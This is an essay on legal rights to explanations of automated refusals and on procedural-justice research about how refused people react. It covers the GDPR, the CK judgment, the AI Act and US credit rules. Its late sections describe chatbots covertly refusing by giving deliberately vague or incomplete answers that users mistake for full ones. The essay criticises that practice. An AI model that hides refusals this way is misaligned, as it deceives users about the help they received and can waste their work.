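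The Austrian court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right is mainly meant to let people contest the decision, so the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation doesn't meet that requirement. CK was therefore entitled to an explanation more useful to her than the formula on the expert's list.

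*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, mentions one suitable method, which is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. The judges also ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

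The word "actually" means that an explanation has to be faithful, much as *Chenery* requires of American agencies.

However, CK's case shows how weak the right can be in practice. She won in 2019 but was still trying to enforce that decision more than five years later. Other people may have benefited sooner. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply. Article 15 also helps only people who ask. Other articles require organisations to disclose in general terms that they use automated decisions, but someone who missed that notice may not know to ask.

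### Credit, high-risk systems and online platforms

Three newer EU laws cover some of the refusals that Article 22 misses. The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that its protections apply when automated processing is merely "involved" in the credit assessment. If a loan officer studies a computer's score and then decides for herself, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR, but does have one under the directive. The applicant can also ask for human intervention and a review of the decision.

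The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a similar right in Article 86. It covers decisions based on the output of most systems the Act lists as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. If such a decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the final choice. But the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so in Górski's view it adds nothing for people refused credit.

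It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that an amendment postponed the rules for listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new dates apply to the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a refused person could argue that it already applies. However, the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a company could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that it owes no explanation before then.

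The Digital Services Act covers companies that host what other people post. When a host removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must usually send the user a statement of reasons. In the statement, the host must give the facts, identify the law or term of service it relied on, disclose whether it used automated means, and explain how to object. The Act is the only one of these laws aimed directly at stopping a form of covert refusal, in which a host hides someone's posts while letting them think everyone can see them.

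Online platforms, except small ones, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, so a platform can't leave them entirely to software. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. Its decisions don't bind the platform, but the platform pays the fees if the user wins.

### American credit notices and the Colorado law

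US law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but for decades it has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty is the same whether a person or a computer made the decision.

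Regulation B distinguishes reasons such as these:

- Inadequate: "You did not reach the qualifying score on our credit scoring system."
- Adequate: "Your income is insufficient for the amount of credit you requested."

The first gives the applicant nothing to check or change. The second suggests asking for a smaller loan, but doesn't show what income the lender recorded. If someone typed $21,000 instead of $41,000, the applicant may conclude that the lender is strict. If the lender used a credit report, another federal law lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute errors in it, but that helps only if the mistake is in the report.

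In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars warning lenders that a model being too complex to explain was no excuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the bureau withdrew these circulars on 12 May 2025, although the statutory duty remained. A lender therefore still has no exemption if its model is too complex for it to find the real reasons, but it has less to fear from the regulator.

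Colorado has gone further than federal law. In May 2026 the legislature re-enacted the state's law on automated decisions, which will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027. The state published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on the draft, objects to reasons that name only a category of data. A rejected job applicant learns little from hearing that the employer considered "employment information". If the employer says that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record or argue that another job should count. Thornhill also asks for protection against avoidable harm during a review, and for records of what the human reviewer considered. The draft rules don't require everything Thornhill proposes.

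### The British change

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Rijo reports that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. A British organisation can now let software alone make most significant decisions without relying on a contract, a specific law or consent. But it must give people information about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result.

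The old restrictions largely remain for health data and other sensitive information. A British lender therefore gains much more freedom than a clinic whose agent reads referrals. A person who is refused has safeguards similar to the EU's, but will find it harder to complain that software shouldn't have made the decision at all. The judgment in CK's case doesn't bind British courts, although they may take it into account.

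### Which refusals each law covers

| Law | Trigger | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Software alone makes a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | General notice that the organisation uses automated decisions | On request: the procedure and principles actually applied | Yes, where the organisation relies on a contract or consent | No separate duty |
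| EU: Consumer Credit Directive | A credit assessment involves automated processing | Prompt notice of a rejection | On request: the logic of the assessment and its effect on the decision | Yes, on request | Bans some discrimination |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 (start date disputed) | A seriously harmful decision based on a listed high-risk system | Separate duty, from December 2027 | On request: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None in Article 86 | No separate duty |
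| EU: Digital Services Act | A host restricts a user's content, payments or account | With each restriction | Facts, the rule relied on and any use of automation | Staff supervise complaints to larger platforms; outside dispute bodies | Hosts must act objectively and proportionately |
| UK: Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Meaningful information about the logic, on request | Yes, on request | No separate duty |
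| US: credit rules | Any refusal of credit | Normally within 30 days | Specific principal reasons | None | Bans discrimination on listed grounds |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | A consequential automated decision | Rules in draft | Explanation of the decision | Yes; details in draft rules | Left mainly to discrimination law |

None of these laws gives Ada a general right to the same answer as another patient with the same needs. Discrimination law helps if the clinic treats her differently because of, say, her race or disability, but not if the agent's answer differs because of how she worded her message.

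None of the rules in the table cover the student who wants half an hour with the scientist. The scientist's agent may refuse him without any human involvement, but missing a conversation is hardly comparable to being refused a loan. The rules also don't cover the patient in South Yorkshire who hung up on the AI receptionist, because the British ones apply only to decisions.

Like most people a chatbot turns down, the researcher who asks an assistant about a pathogen has no right to learn why it refused, though he can request a copy of the personal data the company holds about him, including what he typed. An unanswered question rarely has a legal or similarly significant effect, and answering questions as a general-purpose assistant is not one of the uses on the AI Act's high-risk list. Even if a chatbot counts as a host under the Digital Services Act, which is debatable, declining to write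 something new is different from restricting what a user has posted. The researcher would have a better claim if the company suspended his account.

An assistant could therefore refuse covertly, by giving a deliberately poor answer, without breaking any of the rules in the table. Consumer protection law might help a paying customer whom the company had misled about the product, but only if the customer discovered that the answer was deliberately bad. The law could require an assistant to say openly that it is refusing without also requiring human review of every chatbot refusal, which would cost too much.

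### Lawful explanations that don't expose mistakes

Several papers published in 2026 argue that people who do have a right to an explanation may get little from it. Górski warns of a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply formally without helping anyone. For example, software might report that income accounts for half of the weight in its decisions overall, even though it rejected one applicant because of her credit history. He notes that courts in Amsterdam and Austria nevertheless accepted overall weights as enough, before the judgment in CK's case. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) links his paper to a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, which found that most research meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts had such mixed views of the technical explanations they were shown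 that the study couldn't say that any of the methods satisfied the GDPR.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, examine the method that the press release on CK's case recommends. A counterfactual explanation names a change in someone's data that would have changed the decision. They argue that these explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in the data. Suppose a lender's file wrongly includes a £4,000 debt that belongs to another woman of the same name. The software finds the smallest change that would reverse the refusal and tells the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned £2,000 more. This is true but doesn't mention the debt, so she may spend a year earning more money instead of correcting her file.

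Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, meaning advice on getting a better decision next time, from information that would justify overturning the decision already made. Counterfactual explanations were designed mostly for recourse.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make the argument mathematically in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose the applicant learns that the lender would have accepted someone exactly like her who earned £500 more. She may reasonably think that so small a difference shouldn't matter. If she is right, the software has misjudged one of the two, but its mistake may have been to accept the other person. They prove that a conflict between the software's decisions and the applicant's intuition, even when her intuition is correct, shows only that there is an error somewhere near her case. They reach similar or weaker conclusions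 about other common explanation methods. Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so a lender can admit the error and still refuse her.

They propose three kinds of evidence that would give her a better argument. She could show that the data were wrong and that correct data would have produced a different decision. She could offer relevant information that the software did not use. Or she could show that equally good models produce different results for her.

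As an example of the third kind, suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. All of them perform about equally well, but 70 would refuse her and 30 would accept her. Either the 70 or the 30 must be wrong about her, so at least 30% of the models are wrong. Unless the lender has a reason to trust its chosen model more than the others, it should accept at least a 30% chance that its decision was wrong. That is a good reason for a person to look at her application, though it doesn't prove that she should have the loan. In general, the minimum chance of error is the smaller of the two shares. If all 100 models agreed, the minimum would be zero, although they might all be making the same mistake.

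Freiesleben and colleagues also respond to the pessimism by arguing that the GDPR may already entitle people to this evidence. The right to express a view could include a right to submit new information. The right to an explanation could extend beyond today's standard methods to cover the disagreement between models and a limited chance to test the software with different data. Huang and Grote likewise suggest letting people try a limited number of their own counterfactuals. The applicant could enter her details without the debt and see whether the answer changed, though she would have to know about the debt first.

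The judgment in CK's case gives this reading some support, because the judges tied the explanation to the ability to contest a decision. But they didn't order a company to train extra models or to let customers experiment with its software, and no court has yet adopted the broad reading. Complying with it would also be expensive, and a company might worry that people would use the tests to copy its model. Freiesleben and colleagues respond that it may be questionable whether a company should automate decisions at all if it can't support people who want to contest them.

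Douglas (2025) takes a stricter view in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*. He considers explanations produced after the fact too unreliable for overturning unfair decisions, and would allow full automation only with models simple enough for people to follow. Simpler models would improve the explanations, but wouldn't by themselves reveal the wrong debt, since they can process a false record as easily as complex models can.

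Górski proposes requiring a justification like a judge's, which sets out the facts, the rules and the argument connecting them. People could use this more easily than a list of weights. But a bank could write a persuasive justification that had nothing to do with why its software refused the applicant. The justification would also have to give the actual reasons for the refusal to meet the standard in CK's case.

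Even without these proposals, anyone in the EU can use Article 15 to ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, whether or not software made a decision. The applicant could find the other woman's debt in that copy and have the lender correct the record, but the explanation she received would have given her no reason to look.

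## Does fair procedure help refused people, or only make them accept refusal?

The applicant with the wrong debt in her file may be satisfied with an explanation that never mentions the debt. Since the 1970s, psychologists in the field of procedural justice have studied what makes people judge a procedure fair and how that judgment affects them. They have mostly found that people take bad news better when they think the procedure was fair. That could mean that fair procedure helps refused people, or only that it makes them easier to refuse.

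A change to New Jersey's courts in the 1980s suggests that fair procedure does some good. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes how the state, which had too many lawsuits, began sending car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration, a short informal hearing with a result that either side could reject. Officials expected cases to end sooner, but the cases took longer. Before the change, 92% of these claims ended in private settlements, so few reached trial. Once hearings were available, only 45% were settled privately. In surveys, people on both sides most often said they wanted to tell their side of the story, and they rated this above winning or saving money.

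### Having a say

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a legal scholar, began the research by distinguishing decision control, the power to settle the outcome, from process control, the power to influence which evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. Two people who bargain have both kinds. In a trial with lawyers on each side, they keep only process control. If an investigator gathers the evidence and then decides, they have neither. Chidi also has neither when an agent books the Friday slot from his referral without asking him anything.

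Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various conflicts and ways of resolving them, described without words such as "lawyer" and "judge". A strong majority thought it fairest for each side to have an advocate. Later studies found the same preference in European countries where judges do the investigating, while people in Asian countries were divided between advocates and mediation. But in other experiments by Thibaut and Walker, advocates gave the decision-maker a more lopsided selection of the facts than a neutral investigator did, so the procedure that seemed fairest gave a less accurate picture.

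In *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980), the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules that people use to judge whether a procedure is fair:

- Consistency: it treats everyone the same way, and does so over time.
- Bias suppression: the decision-maker has no personal stake or prejudice.
- Accuracy: it relies on good information.
- Correctability: someone can change a wrong decision.
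- Representativeness: it takes account of the concerns of everyone affected.
- Ethicality: it doesn't use deception, bribery or other immoral means.

The list covers treating like cases alike and the chance to challenge a decision, but it has no rule about giving reasons. Researchers began studying explanations later in the 1980s, as part of how managers treat their staff. They also haven't settled which rules matter most, and *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) still listed this as an open question.

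Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control because it improved their chances of a good result. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler suggested that people also care what a procedure shows about their standing in a group. An official who listens politely shows people that they count. If Thibaut and Walker's explanation were complete, nobody would value a chance to speak after the decision was final.

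Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in 1990, in an experiment that MacCoun describes. Students did a work task, and the experimenter decided how much work each of them had to do. He assigned them at random to three conditions:

- No say: he announced the workload without asking for opinions.
- A say before the decision: he described a demanding workload as tentative, invited the students' views, and then set one closer to what they had asked for.
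- A say after the decision: he announced a workload, told the students that it was final, invited their views anyway, and then calmly repeated his decision.

Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, which isn't surprising, since they had also seen the experimenter move towards their view. But students who spoke after the decision still rated the procedure significantly fairer than those who never spoke. They also felt they had more control, although the experimenter had told them that nothing they said could change the result.

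Ada may therefore appreciate being asked for her views even after the clinic has booked Ben, instead of resenting the pretence. Lind and colleagues warned that if people respond this well when they know their comments won't count, a decision-maker who hides that fact could expect an even better response. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, add that people who have a say come to think they will get what they want. A booking agent that invites Chidi to explain why he needs a Friday therefore also raises his hopes, so it shouldn't ask unless his answer could change something.

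### Explaining bad news

Procedure matters most to people who lose. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 studies in 1996 and found that the fairness of a procedure typically had a larger effect on people's reactions when the outcome was bad than when it was good. For example, suppose patients rate the clinic out of ten:

| | Careless procedure | Careful procedure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient got the slot | 7 | 8 | 1 |
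| Clinic refused the patient | 3 | 6 | 3 |

In these invented figures, the careful procedure adds one point for Ben and three for Ada, which narrows the gap between them from four points to two.

Lind and another psychologist, Kees van den Bos, explain part of this by arguing that people often can't tell whether an outcome is fair, so they judge it by the procedure. In their experiments, having a say made less difference to participants who knew what other people had received. Ada doesn't know who got the Friday slot or why, so she has little to judge by except how the agent treated her. If the clinic published how long routine and urgent patients wait, she would depend less on the agent's manners.

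How an organisation accounts for a refusal also matters. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) distinguishes three kinds of account. Someone who gives an excuse admits the event is bad but denies responsibility for it. Someone who gives a justification accepts responsibility but argues that the event isn't so bad or serves a higher purpose. Someone who apologises accepts responsibility and doesn't try to make the event look better.

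Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, combined results from 54 independent samples, mostly concerning workplaces. Explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and how they behaved afterwards, especially after bad outcomes. Excuses worked better than justifications.

This is a problem for a gatekeeper that has to choose between competing claims. "The scanner broke down" is an excuse, while "We gave the slot to a more urgent patient" is a justification. If the scanner is working, the clinic refused Ada because it preferred Ben's claim, so an honest explanation would be a justification. An agent that tells her there was never a slot on Friday is giving a false excuse, and this evidence suggests she may well prefer it to the truth.

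However, excuses don't always work best. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a study of companies' replies to complaints, in which customers responded better when the company took responsibility than when it denied it. They suggest that people who complain have already decided whom to blame, so an excuse might satisfy Ada in the agent's first message but annoy her once she has rung to object. Another study of dissatisfied customers, *Explanations*, found that excuses and apologies were more satisfying than justifications only when customers thought the explanation was of high quality.

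Politeness without substance can do harm. Skarlicki, Folger and Gee found in 2004 that people who got bad news with a courteous message or an apology, but no real content, thought it less fair and were more likely to suspect manipulation than people who got no message at all. An agent that tells Chidi only that it completely understands his frustration may make the refusal seem less fair to him.

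Explanations can also have a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 samples, with 3,481 participants, from experiments on job applicants. Applicants who got an explanation thought the process fairer and were more motivated, and the extra motivation helped them score higher on cognitive ability tests. An explanation can only improve a test score if it comes before the test, so the clinic could tell patients how it ranks requests before they make them. Ada would then know to mention her worsening symptoms.

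In Truxillo and colleagues' review, the effects on fairness were larger in real hiring than in laboratories, which is some evidence that they don't come entirely from students reacting to made-up situations.

### Does fair treatment change what people do?

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler argued that fair treatment makes people see an authority as legitimate, meaning it has the right to decide, and that they then obey it even when they wouldn't be caught disobeying. He interviewed people in Chicago twice. Their opinion of the police and courts in the first interview predicted their later obedience to the law better than their earlier obedience predicted their later opinion. *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* (Tyler, Goff and MacCoun, 2015) describes a shift in American debates about policing towards public trust, which a presidential task force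 had highlighted that year.

But people may accept a decision without changing their behaviour. Tyler and Huo surveyed Californians who had dealt with the police or courts, and published the results in 2002. They used standardised coefficients, which show how strongly each factor is linked to the result when the others stay the same:

| | Trust in the authority's motives | Fair treatment | Fair outcome |
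|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the decision | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Complying with it | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Fair treatment was much more strongly linked to acceptance than a fair outcome was, but only weakly linked to compliance. Tyler and Huo suggested that people may also comply because they fear punishment.

Correlations like these don't establish what causes what. People might trust the police because officers treat them well, or they might already trust the police and so see the same conduct as fair. James Gibson, a political scientist, raised this objection in 1989. In a national survey, he found correlations of 0.42 between perceived fairness and legitimacy, 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance, and only 0.05 between fairness and acceptance. The last was not statistically significant. Tyler and a colleague replied that their theory predicted this result. If fairness affects acceptance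 only through legitimacy, the expected correlation between them is 0.42 × 0.15, or about 0.06.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show which way causation runs. If legitimacy caused both the perception of fairness and the acceptance, the expected correlation would also be 0.42 × 0.15. MacCoun thinks causation almost surely runs in both directions.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, extend the criticism. They see no good evidence that policies to make police treat people more fairly increase legitimacy and so lead more people to obey the law. They say that Tyler, in a 2017 reply to an earlier version of their argument, thought they were objecting to a lack of randomised experiments. But their main point is that people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from history, family and community, and a few encounters with officers are unlikely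 to change them. Trinkner (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, takes up another of their criticisms, that law-abiding people may judge the police more kindly because they are law-abiding.

In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 120 high-crime places in three American cities, and the 28 officers who would police them, to two groups. Officers in one group received intensive training in fair treatment, while those in the other worked under a standard condition. The trained officers behaved more fairly and made many fewer arrests. Crime in the places they policed fell by 14% relative to the other places, and residents were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. But there was no significant difference in how fair or legitimate residents thought the police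 were.

Better training therefore did some good, but apparently not in the way Tyler's theory predicts, since residents' view of police legitimacy hardly changed. This also means an organisation can treat people more fairly without their noticing. If the clinic judged its agent only by patients' ratings, it might drop a real improvement because the ratings had not changed.

Nagin and Telep still want the police to treat people fairly, because they think this has value whether or not it reduces crime. A clinic could take the same view of its patients. It would still have reason to send Ada a considerate message, even though one message is unlikely to change her opinion of a health service she has used for forty years.

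### When a machine is involved

ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 2026) reports similar effects when a decision-maker uses AI. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

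The explanations also made people less inclined to appeal. Their average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with one about the process and 4.33 with one about the outcome. Feeling respected by the court accounted for 61% to 72% of the increase in trust that came with an explanation.

ResponseSource presents the lower intention to appeal as a sign of trust in the courts. Whether it is good news depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a court rules against 100 people, and 20 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, half of each group appeals. Explanations could then halve the number of appeals in two very different ways:

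| | Wrongly refused people who appeal (of 20) | Rightly refused people who appeal (of 80) | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Explanations that inform | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Explanations that only soothe | 5 | 20 | 25 |

Explanations that inform people help those with a good case to recognise it and save the others a wasted appeal, while explanations that only soothe leave 15 wrong rulings unchallenged, five more than if the court had given no explanation. The average intention to appeal doesn't show which kind of explanation people received. Similarly, a fall in complaints after a clinic introduces an AI agent doesn't show whether the agent is informing patients or only soothing them.

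Less is known about how people react to human oversight and to the chance of an appeal. Yurrita and colleagues compared both with explanations in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), a study of 267 people who considered automated loan decisions. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight had any effect. Oversight can still be useful, because a reviewer can correct mistakes even if knowing about the reviewer doesn't reassure applicants.

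### Liking an answer that hides the refusal

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues on chatbot refusals shows most clearly how much feeling fairly treated can differ from being fairly treated. Each participant asked four chatbots two questions each, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. For each question, participants were given an innocent or a harmful motive to adopt. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for ways to offend people. GPT-4o had written all the responses beforehand. For some participants, the chatbots refused the harmful requests and fully answered the innocent ones. For the others, they did the reverse.

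The refusals took four forms. A direct refusal gave no reason, and an explained refusal gave one. A redirection declined the request but offered something related. The fourth was partial compliance, the vague answer that gives general information and never mentions a refusal. The following average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, come from adding the effects that they estimated to the scores for full answers:

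| Response | Helpful | Satisfying | Ethically appropriate | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 |
| Vague answer | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 |

The last column shows how transparent people thought the chatbot was in deciding what to disclose. The vague answers hid that decision, yet they scored 0.16 points higher than refusals that stated it and gave the reason. That gap is small and may be due to chance. But even if people rated the two equally, they couldn't tell a chatbot that was being open with them from one that was hiding something.

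This is probably because many of them didn't realise they had been refused. When people rated how far the chatbot had complied with the request, vague answers scored 1.34 points below full answers, while explained refusals scored 3.39 points below.

Ratings of ethical appropriateness are no better a guide to what is right. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while the user's motive explained 0.04%. Participants judged the chatbot's ethics largely by how much of an answer they got, whether they planned to use it for fraud or to teach a class.

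Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a design philosophy, and part of the idea is sound, because general information can be useful and is often safe to give. But their vague answers both gave general information and hid the refusal. They could have separated the two by testing the same information with a sentence telling the user that it leaves out the details. The redirections come closest to this, and people found them much less satisfying than the vague answers. That suggests people liked not being told no, although the redirections also changed the topic, which may have annoyed them.

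The vaccine researcher could lose more from a vague answer than from an open refusal. If an assistant deliberately gives him an incomplete method and he thinks it's complete, he may spend weeks on an experiment that can't work.

### Soothing people instead of helping them

MacCoun gives an example of how officials can use this research. At a settlement conference in an American court, the lawyers agreed on terms without their clients. One of them warned that his client might reject the deal because she wanted a proper hearing, so the judge staged one. He wore his robe and had her give her account from the witness stand, with no audience, and she then accepted the settlement. MacCoun also recalls an insurance executive who asked how to make meetings with claims staff more formal so that fewer customers would contest the result.

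The sociologist Erving Goffman described this kind of treatment in *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952). After a con, one of the swindlers stays behind to help the victim accept the loss quietly and go home. Goffman thought complaint departments in shops do something similar. MacCoun connects the practice with "false consciousness", the Marxist idea that institutions keep the people they mistreat from seeing how bad the treatment is.

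Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports the worry that fair procedure only makes people accept refusal. In federal courts in nine states, people could accept or reject an arbitration award. Their choice was more strongly linked to how fair they thought the procedure was (0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). In another study, of 996 people who had lost their jobs, how they felt their employer had treated them during the dismissal predicted whether they sued better than how much money they could expect to win. Lind and colleagues estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by making people feel they had been treated honestly and respectfully. Some of that saving would come from avoiding pointless lawsuits, but some might come from people with a good case dropping it.

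Procedure that seems fair can also make it easier for an organisation to refuse or burden more people. Thacher (2019), in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, describes how Chicago's police chief told officers to explain street stops politely, which he called "selling" the stops. Recorded stops roughly tripled during his first two years. Thacher objects that politeness doesn't settle whether the police should have stopped those people. Milwaukee's police also set out to stop more people, but told officers to search people less and to give warnings instead of fines where possible, so that each stop did less harm.

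Some people conclude from a famous experiment that even an empty reason is enough. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published it in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). An experimenter asked people who were about to use a photocopier to let her go first. She either gave no reason, gave a real one (she was in a rush), or gave an empty one (she had to make copies). This is how many people let her go ahead:

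| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for five pages, but for twenty it worked no better than giving no reason. People seem to have considered the reason once the request would inconvenience them, as a refusal usually does. The experiment also didn't test refusal, because the people who heard the reasons were deciding whether to let someone else use the photocopier. Skarlicki and colleagues' finding that empty courtesy backfires is closer to Ada's situation.

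Refused people are harder to fool than the worst cases suggest. When participants in one experiment had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction unfair however good the trial had been. So if Ada knows that her symptoms have got worse, a pleasant message may not persuade her that she can safely wait three weeks. Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that people weigh an explanation's arguments when they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise or the number of arguments. They note that this still needs testing. If they are right, AI agents are a particular risk, because they can produce an expert-sounding message with five arguments for any decision.

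If the clinic tries many wordings and keeps the one that produces the fewest complaints, it may end up with a message that discourages people like Ada from pointing out a mistake, even if nobody there intends it to.

### From what people like to what they are owed

Tyler has said that his research doesn't address whether people ought to defer to authorities. Thacher argues that a tactic that gets people to comply still needs moral scrutiny, because manipulation can get them to comply too. So patients' liking for explanations doesn't by itself give a clinic a duty to explain, just as a scientist isn't obliged to see students because many of them would love half an hour with her.

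The findings can still support an argument for a duty. Someone who judges procedures by their results needs to know those results, and the research gives good evidence that being ignored upsets people and that being heard matters to them. New Jersey's litigants chose a slower process to get a hearing, which is stronger evidence than a rating on a form. The research can also show how to carry out a duty well. If the clinic owes Ada an explanation, a detailed and considerate one will usually work better than a brief, cold one.

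Other arguments for procedural duties depend much less on how people react. Ada needs to know that urgency decided the booking, even if explanations bore her and a lie would leave her happier.

It is also unclear whether a duty should follow what people prefer before a decision or what they prefer afterwards. Tyler, Huo and Lind found in 1999 that people chose the procedure that seemed likely to get them the best outcome, but after the decision they judged it by how well it had treated them. Before the booking, Ada would probably prefer an agent that reads her referral carefully to one that is pleasant to talk to. If the clinic surveys patients only afterwards, it will mostly learn how pleasant they found the agent.

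MacCoun proposes checking whether people's beliefs about a procedure match what happened. The clinic could ask a sample of refused patients whether they got what they asked for, what decided the outcome, and what they could do if they think it was a mistake, then compare their answers with its records. A patient who gives the agent the highest rating but thinks it is still looking for a Friday slot would answer the first question incorrectly.

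## What reasons must the agent give, and when may it withhold them?

When the clinic's agent refuses Chidi, it could tell him five things: that the answer is no, which rule it applied, which facts it relied on, why another patient's claim prevailed, and what he can do next. A gatekeeper may have a good excuse for withholding one of these things but not the others, even though people often call all of them "giving reasons".

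### A notice for Chidi

The clinic could send Chidi this message:

- **The answer:** "We can't offer you a scan on a Friday. We have no other Friday slot, and we aren't holding a future one for you."
- **The rule:** "Urgent patients get free slots first. Everyone else gets them in order of request."
- **The facts:** "Your doctor marked your referral as routine. We recorded Friday as the day you would prefer."
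- **The competing claim:** "The slot went to a patient whose doctor had marked the referral as urgent."
- **The next step:** "If Friday is the only day you can come, reply and tell us why. A member of staff who can change bookings will answer by tomorrow evening."

The sentence about his preference is probably the most useful to Chidi, because he can see at once that it's wrong. The notice also doesn't violate anyone's privacy, since all the facts in it are about him.

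Chidi can tell from the sentence about the competing claim that he lost out to another patient rather than being ineligible, so he knows it may be worth asking again. The agent states that a doctor had marked the referral as urgent, not that the other patient's need was greater, because it knows only about the mark. The sentence is still true if Ben's surgery marked his scan as urgent by mistake.

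Chidi learns which of the clinic's two published categories the other patient was in, but nothing about Ben's illness, his age or when he asked. That protects Ben unless Chidi can work out who he is, for example because they are neighbours and Ben has mentioned a Friday scan. In that case, the clinic could say only that the slot went to a patient with higher priority, which tells Chidi a little less.

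### What developers ask of their models

Askell and colleagues require Claude to tell users what it can't help with, whatever the operator prefers, but don't require it to say why. Sometimes it won't know why, as with the airline's unexplained rule about the weather. If the clinic told its agent not to discuss Fridays, the agent could truthfully tell Chidi only that it can't discuss them. Guessing at the clinic's purpose would be worse than giving no reason, because Chidi would take the guess for the clinic's own explanation.

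OpenAI's October 2025 specification sets a higher standard. When a full answer would include restricted material, OpenAI wants the model to explain briefly why it can't give one, then help as far as it safely can. This is only a guideline, the level of instruction that context overrides most easily. It also doesn't protect users who explicitly state an illicit purpose. They may be told only "Sorry, I can't help with that."

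The specification is stricter about omissions required by local law. If a country's law makes the model leave out something that OpenAI would otherwise allow, the model must tell the user in every affected response what type of information it removed and why.

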